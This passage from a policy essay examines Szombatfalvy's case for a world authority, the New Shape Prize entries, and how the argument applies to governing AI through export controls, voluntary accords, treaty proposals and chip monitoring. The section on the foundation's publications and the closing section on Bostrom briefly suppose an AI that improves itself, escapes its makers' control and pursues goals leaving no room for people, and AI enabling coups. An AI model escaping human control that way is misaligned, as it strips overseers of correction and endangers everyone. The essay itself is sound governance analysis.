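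This is odd from someone who held that people in risky businesses should never stake more than they can bear to lose. A tyranny that nobody could overthrow is plainly an irreplaceable loss, the kind he thought worth almost any sacrifice to prevent once the probability was more than negligible. Caplan's 25 per cent, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 1 in 3,500 a year. Szombatfalvy guessed that air passengers would tolerate at most one crash per 100,000 flights. That is a risk per flight rather than per year, but he could hardly call 1 in 3,500 negligible. Anyone who followed his rule consistently would have to make almost any sacrifice to avoid a world authority, and also to avoid nuclear war, even if that meant creating a world authority.

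In chapter 6 he drops the rule without saying so. He writes that if no design can rule out abuse, people should compare the risks of the best available design with those of keeping sovereign states, and adopt the design only if its risks are obviously smaller. This is the right method, and it could favour him. If the chance of a major nuclear war were 0.3 per cent a year, the chance over a century would be 26 per cent. Someone who believed that might accept Caplan's odds, provided the new authority ended the danger. It might not, since a rebellious region could hide warheads or build new ones.

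Most of the danger of tyranny comes from the monopoly on force. If a climate assembly went wrong, members that had kept their armies and the right to leave could withdraw. Szombatfalvy could therefore have much of what he wants on the climate with little risk of an irreversible mistake. Total disarmament would remove that safeguard, and to justify the world army he would need the estimate of nuclear risk that he declined to make.

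### Legitimacy

Szombatfalvy opposes any requirement that member states be "democratic in the western sense of the word". He argues that it would make meaningful negotiations impossible from the start, giving China as the example, and so increase the risk of catastrophe. The United Nations also admits dictatorships. Nordangård, a hostile critic who presents the foundation as part of an elite project for a new global order, quotes Szombatfalvy's remark without his reason for it.

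Including unelected governments in Szombatfalvy's assembly is still a serious weakness, because they would help make binding law for people who elect their own governments. Who votes matters less in the UN General Assembly, which can mostly only make recommendations. Instead of democracy, Szombatfalvy requires leaders to work for their peoples' long-range welfare, but he doesn't say who would judge this, and every dictator claims to do it. By contrast, the nine members of what became the European Union identified their communities in 1973 as a "union of democratic states", according to The Loop's *Democratic global governance beyond Westphalia*.

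Even much weaker bodies face this complaint. An essay from the Social Science Research Council cites two American legal scholars, Jeremy Rabkin and Jed Rubenfeld. Rabkin considers multilateral institutions illegitimate because elites set their agendas and the public cannot hold them directly to account. Rubenfeld calls international organisations "everything but democratic".

Szombatfalvy's wealth adds to the suspicion, although he was a billionaire only in kronor, with about 150 million dollars. His money gave him no power over any government, but it let him set the question for the prize his foundation launched in 2016. Mats Andersson, then head of the foundation, told NDTV that it had no preconceived views about the prize. Yet Whitfield, in *The Right Question to Save the World?*, quotes a rule that excluded any model that assumed all states should be democracies. The foundation also told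 entrants that rapid population growth was a major problem, as Szombatfalvy had said in his book. Evanoff, in *Rise of the Prize*, argues that philanthropists who sponsor such contests cannot take credit for the benefits while denying responsibility for the harms. He wants them to consult experts and the public before, during and after a contest.

Defenders of global democracy would give the authority to voters. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argued in *Global Democracy* (2008) for a world parliament that the world's people elect directly. Luis Cabrera argues in *The Humble Cosmopolitan* (2020) that the charge of arrogance made against global democracy applies to sovereign states, because sovereignty allows a government to dismiss complaints from people it harms. One of his examples is the Dalit activists who took their case against caste discrimination in India to UN bodies. This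 is a good reply to anyone who thinks the present system is democratic, since a farmer in Bangladesh, for example, has no vote on American or Chinese emissions.

But a world parliament needs free elections everywhere, including in China, and Szombatfalvy had ruled out making democracy a condition. Tännsjö later argued in *From Despotism to Democracy* (2023) that a global despotism may have to come before democracy. That undermines most of the reply to Kant and Caplan, since a despot without rivals has little reason to hold elections.

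### Is there time?

Rob Bailey of the London think tank Chatham House told NDTV in 2016 that, for limiting climate change, "there isn't enough time for grand plans anyway". Within two years, he said, the world would have enough power plants to cause more than 2 °C of warming if they all ran for their full lifetimes. He thought grand plans could still help deal with the consequences, such as food shortages and migration, before things got "really hairy" from 2030 onward.

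Szombatfalvy writes that solidarity once stopped at the family, then spread to the tribe, the region and the nation, and must now take in humanity. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro described a similar trend in 1978. He estimated that the world had about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, and projected that the decline in their number would lead to a single world state around the year 2300. The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003) that people and states fight for recognition as equals, and that as weapons make these fights more destructive, only a common monopoly on force can secure that recognition. He expected a world state within a century or two.

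The historical trend is weaker evidence for a future world state than it looks. Many of the old mergers came about by conquest, which is not a viable way to unite nuclear powers, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193, mostly because empires broke up. Even if Wendt is right, his world state would arrive too late for the climate decisions that Szombatfalvy thought most urgent, so Bailey can be right as well.

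### The New Shape Prize

Szombatfalvy tried to fill the gap he considered most serious, the lack of a proposal. In November 2016 his foundation offered 5 million dollars for new models of global decision-making. In the launch announcement from the Global Challenges Foundation (2016), he said that the world was trying to solve "today's problems with yesterday's tools". But he also praised the ingenuity that had eradicated diseases, reduced poverty and stabilised the ozone hole, which people had achieved with the tools he called outdated.

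AlphaGamma's *The Global Challenges Prize 2017* reproduces the brief, which gave entrants up to 5,500 words to describe their model and 2,750 to show that it met seven criteria. Decisions had to serve all humankind and come without crippling delays. The model needed means to enforce them, fair financing, a guarantee against war, room for revision, and safeguards that could invalidate abuses of power. It also had to be achievable in the foreseeable future, and therefore acceptable to the major states. Their acceptance is the hard condition to meet, because a body strong enough to guarantee peace would have to be able to restrain them.

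The foundation received 2,702 entries from 122 countries. Regional and global panels chose 14 finalists, who each defended their proposal in private before a jury chaired by Maria Ivanova, a professor of global governance. Dahl (2018), one of the winners, describes the process in *New Shape Forum, Stockholm*. In May 2018 three entries received 600,000 dollars each, 1.8 million in all, although the brief had promised to distribute the whole 5 million. The foundation does not appear to have published the jury's reasons. Nordangård writes that the jury found no entry that met all the criteria, which would explain the smaller sum, but he gives no source.

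The entry Dahl wrote with Augusto Lopez-Claros and Maja Groff comes closest to Szombatfalvy's plan. According to Democracy Without Borders' summary, they would revise the UN Charter to create a directly elected General Assembly, a second chamber for civil society and a standing UN army. A Charter amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any of the five could therefore block the reform, and a stronger Assembly would reduce their power.

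Samarasinghe (2018), in *A Truly Global Partnership*, avoids that problem by leaving the Charter unchanged. She calls reform of the Security Council a red herring and considers a fast, wholesale transformation risky. Under her plan, states would share the governing boards of UN agencies with businesses, non-governmental organisations and youth groups. The board of the World Food Programme, for example, would grow from 36 states to 72 members, half non-state. The agencies would also hand most of their development work to outside bidders so that the UN could concentrate on tasks such as resolving conflicts.

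Samarasinghe miscalculates in her funding example. Ten companies with revenues of 5 billion dollars, each paying 0.01 per cent, would raise 5 million dollars, not the 500 million she gives. The larger problem, by Szombatfalvy's standard, is that her plan would give the UN no new power to bind a state.

The remaining winner, *AI-Supported Global Governance through Bottom-Up Deliberation* (Zanganehpour 2018), relies on technology. Citizens would receive a secure digital identity and use AI tools to draft proposals, test their likely effects and find common ground. Citizens' parliaments would debate the most popular ideas, and a global parliament of mayors would put forward policies that national governments were unwilling to adopt. These bodies would at first compete with existing institutions and eventually replace them. Disputes would go to an online court whose rulings bind those who opt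 in, so a government could avoid them by staying out.

The jury thus rewarded one plan that had real power but that the major states would probably reject, and two that they might accept because they would lose little by it. This doesn't prove that no design can be both strong and acceptable. Evanoff points out that judging essays is subjective and that even first-rate judges misjudge untested ideas. But Szombatfalvy had thought the main obstacle was the lack of a detailed proposal. After the contest there were plenty, and the remaining obstacle was getting powerful states to agree to one.

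### From a new body to UN reform

The foundation set up five working groups and took their proposals to the Paris Peace Forum in November 2018, according to Global Challenges Foundation's *Quarterly Report #7, November 2018* (2018). It did not pick a single design to campaign for. Since then it has put much of its effort into improving the United Nations. Global Challenges Foundation's *Five ways UN can help solve the global trust crisis* (2023) presents Samarasinghe's suggestions for rebuilding trust in the organisation, which include more transparent appointments and a regular role for non-state groups. It does not mention an assembly that can overrule states.

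The foundation also worked with the Stimson Center, an American think tank, on preparations for the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. Nordangård expected the summit to give the UN extensive authority in a major global crisis. Governments adopted a Pact for the Future there, promising to reform the Security Council and respond better to global shocks, but the pact is not legally binding and no state gave up its final say.

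## How the argument applies to artificial intelligence

Szombatfalvy built his case mainly on the climate and nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) is not among his four mega-problems, and he seems never to have discussed it in public. It does not appear in his book, in the 2016 interview that Turula summarised, or in his foreword to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Challenges Quarterly Risk Report November 2016* (2016). He came closest in his 2015 preface to the Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, the full version of the report by Armstrong and Pamlin. AI was one of the twelve risks, though he did not name it. He wrote that some of the risks "may sound like pure science fiction", but that many scientists took them seriously, so it was best to include them.

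In his book, Szombatfalvy points out that doctors can learn by studying individual patients without endangering the species, whereas nobody can safely test the limits of the climate, because there is only one. The distinction is useful for AI, which falls somewhere in between. A company can test a model thousands of times before release and withdraw it if it misbehaves, but if the company permanently lost control of a model, it could not try again.

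### What his foundation has published

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University, wrote the AI entry in the 2015 report. He argued that an AI with human-level skills might improve its own design, become far more intelligent than people and pursue goals that leave no room for them. Neither its makers nor an international regulator could easily control such an AI. A world authority would therefore have to act before anyone built one, while the evidence of danger was still in dispute. The report put the chance of an "infinite" loss from AI at between 0 and 10 per cent over a hundred years. Szombatfalvy's method requires judging whether a risk is negligible, and a range that starts at zero can't settle that.

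Armstrong was also less sure than Szombatfalvy that global coordination would help. He thought its advantages were clear if the world ended up with many AIs of limited power. But if the first group to succeed gained a decisive lead, that group's choices would matter more than the state of international relations. He added that a safe and very capable AI could combat most of the other risks on the list, so delay has a drawback with AI that it doesn't have with nuclear weapons.

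The Global Challenges Foundation kept AI on its list of catastrophic risks. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Annual Report 2018* has one chapter on the risk from AI and another on its governance. But *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* covers AI only in military decision-making, which leaves out the danger that Armstrong thought worst.

The political scientist Denise Garcia wrote the 2026 article. Armies already use AI systems that analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. Garcia worries that these systems fail unpredictably in situations unlike their training data, and that their speed leaves people less time to think. She considers AI in nuclear command and early warning the gravest risk. In 1983 Petrov correctly distrusted his computer, but an officer with less time and a system that had always been accurate would find that much harder.

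The report's overview of military AI describes voluntary principles, with no penalties for ignoring them and no single body in charge. This is close to Szombatfalvy's diagnosis. Garcia's remedies are more modest than his. She wants transparency, legal accountability, safeguards and permanent forums for cooperation.

### Why developers race

Many harms from AI are national problems that a country can handle itself, for example by deciding whether schoolchildren may use chatbots. The catastrophic risks fit Szombatfalvy's idea of a global problem much better. A criminal in one country can use a model from another to attack hospitals in a third, and national borders would not contain an AI that nobody controlled.

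Competition makes these risks harder to manage. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 report describes a model called "Racing to the precipice", in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI and each can save time by taking fewer precautions. Without enforceable agreements, every team takes more risk than it would like.

In a simple example, two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both test carefully, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 50. A company that skips the tests is sure to beat a careful rival, but it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize and costs each company 200. It can then expect 70 (90 per cent of 100, minus 10 per cent of 200), while the careful rival can expect to lose 20. If both skip the tests and the chance of disaster is still 10 per cent, each can expect 25. Each company therefore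 does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, and both end up with 25 instead of 50. A law that required only one of them to test would leave that company with an expected loss of 20, because its rival would still skip.

The example so far supports Szombatfalvy, but the result changes if the disaster would cost each company 600. A company that skips the tests while its rival is careful then gets only 30, less than the 50 it would get by being careful too. Each company would therefore be careful if it could be sure that the other would be. They would need a way to check on each other, but not necessarily an authority above them. The need for a supranational body is therefore weaker if AI is extremely dangerous and the competitors all know it, and stronger if they disagree about the danger or expect others to bear most of the damage. The latter seems closer to the truth at present.

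Inspectors should confirm that a laboratory is keeping to the rules without revealing its progress, because teams in the racing model behave more safely when they don't know how far their rivals have got.

Diplomacy on AI has been as slow as Szombatfalvy would have expected. The Science Diplomat (November 2026) reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November to start drafting rules. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. When the talks began, the AI successes that stood out to Armstrong were a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and Google's self-driving car.

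Garcia explains that the Geneva talks work by consensus, which makes breakthroughs hard. The UN General Assembly can vote instead, and in November 2024, 165 states supported a resolution on military AI and only two opposed it. But she warns that a treaty negotiated there might not win over the major military powers. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has not won them over either.

### A few companies and two leading states

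The best reply to Szombatfalvy is that few actors need to agree. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable models. These companies need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which very few factories can make. National law, or a deal between the two countries, might therefore reduce much of the risk.

The US government has already shown that one state can act quickly without a global decision. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. But the Commerce Department's order could not apply to a Chinese developer, and people outside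 the United States had no say in it.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi also set a small precedent for a bilateral deal by agreeing that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of verification, and neither side had to give up anything it wanted, so it is weak evidence that harder bargains are possible.

Open-weight models weaken the reply, but to different degrees for national law and for a bilateral deal. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. No government can recall the downloaded copies. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *Open-weight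 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports a longer gap for cybersecurity.

Purely American rules are very unlikely to work in the long run. If Washington held its own companies back and Chinese developers kept their present pace, they would catch up with today's best public models in about three months. They might slow down without American models to learn from, but probably not for long. Control of the frontier therefore gives software companies months to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find. This delay is valuable, but it wouldn't stop anyone from eventually getting the dangerous ability.

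A deal between the two governments would hold up better, because the companies that release the strongest open models also answer to one or the other. It could require tests before any release of weights. It would weaken as training became cheaper and companies in more countries could afford it. It could not control weights already in circulation, and neither could a world assembly unless it had the power to search private computers.

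### Which rules bind

Most existing international arrangements on AI are voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and a group of companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

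The American framework for testing models before release is harder to classify. A June 2026 executive order called it voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the framework gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's analysis treats it as a licensing system in practice, and refusing to take part would be risky for a company after what happened to Anthropic's models.

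The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security includes more countries but is weaker. The Next Web (November 2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

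The United Nations has set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess the evidence but may not prescribe policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others talk. In an interview at the Dialogue, published by United Nations University as *You Can’t Regulate AI Without Fully Understanding It*, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, says that policymakers need to know enough to recognise when a company's claims don't hold up. Szombatfalvy made much the same complaint about politicians and climate risk. *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, November 2026) reports that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight.

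| Arrangement | Whom it covers | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Companies within American reach | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer AI in the Union | Yes, with fines |
| US pre-release testing | Leading developers in the US | Formally no, in practice largely |
| White House accord | Companies that signed | No |
| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies | No |
| UN panel and dialogue | All UN members | No |
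| Guterres's framework | All countries, if they agree | Does not exist yet |

This supports Szombatfalvy's claim that no effective supranational body exists, though the European Union is a regional exception. Its AI Act makes developers of the largest models assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that want European customers. But it exempts military uses, and a developer can avoid it by staying out of the European market.

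### Two proposals for a treaty

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more capable AI until it could go ahead safely. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using existing models.

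Verification would rely mainly on monitoring chips. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, would have to keep it in a facility open to monitoring. The limit is so low because the cap is low enough for about 320 H100s, each performing roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, to reach it in three months, and that many would fit easily into an ordinary data centre. A hidden cluster of 16 would need about five years. If a state broke the rules, or refused to join and pressed ahead, members could respond with measures ranging from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, force.

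The cap would lose its effect if training became more efficient. If the computation needed for a given result fell to a third each year, then after four years a permitted run could achieve what takes about 80 times as much computation today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research into making training more efficient. This is the proposal's weakest point, because a few people can work on an algorithm in secret far more easily than a state can hide a large data centre. A ban would also restrict what scientists may study and publish, including some work with harmless uses. The threat of force would be least credible against the nuclear powers that matter most. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

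Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed something milder in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Their treaty would let development continue, but above a set amount of computation it would require audits of the model, the developer's security against theft and how the company is run. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

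This would be easier to start because several institutes already exist. But each institute belongs to a government, which may not want its leading company to pause while a foreign competitor continues. If the network could order a pause against that government's wishes, it would be a supranational body in Szombatfalvy's sense, and states would resist it as they resist other such bodies. If it could not, the treaty would have the weakness he saw in voluntary agreements. China was also not a member when the network formed in 2024, and audits that left out Chinese developers would do little to slow the race.

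The audit treaty looks more attainable, but the chip treaty looks more likely to stop a dangerous model if states joined it. The two could share inspections, so governments might begin with audits and a register of large clusters, then decide whether to call a halt once the evidence is clearer. Armstrong's warning is a reason not to wait too long, since control might already be lost by the time the evidence is clear.

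### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general argument for strong global enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The acknowledgements in the Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 report credit Bostrom with making it possible for the foundation to work with his Oxford institute.

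Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from simple household materials. If only one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be about 8,000 people today, and police who act after a crime would be too late. Preventing attacks would take extremely effective policing everywhere, because a single country that failed to police its people could endanger all the others. The world would also need effective global governance to protect it from black balls that would tempt states, such as a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first. Bostrom argues that if the urn contains a black ball, which he does not claim to know, civilisation will probably be devastated unless it has acquired such policing and governance.

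Bostrom's argument supports Szombatfalvy's conclusion better than Szombatfalvy's own does in one respect. Szombatfalvy reasons from problems that states handle badly, so every success without a world authority weakens his case. Such successes don't weaken Bostrom's argument, because one failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe. But acting on Bostrom's argument would also require far greater powers. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI screens the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He warns that a despot could use such powers.

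AI makes that warning more serious. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informers in 1989, around one for every 60 inhabitants, and could still follow only some people closely, whereas AI could listen to everyone. AI could also replace people whose refusal to cooperate has brought down governments. In Hungary in 1956, some soldiers joined the uprising, and the regime survived only because Soviet troops intervened. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders have always needed many people's cooperation, and that AI could remove this need. A world authority with AI police would have no foreign rivals and would not depend on soldiers who might refuse orders.

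An authority over AI would not need such powers while the most capable models require large data centres. It could register chips and inspect buildings, leave states in control of their armies, and never collect data on private citizens. This would make it much safer than the body Szombatfalvy proposed or the one Bostrom imagined. It would become less effective as models became more efficient, because dangerous models would need fewer chips. If they ran on ordinary computers, inspecting data centres would no longer be enough, and enforcing a ban would mean watching what people do at home.
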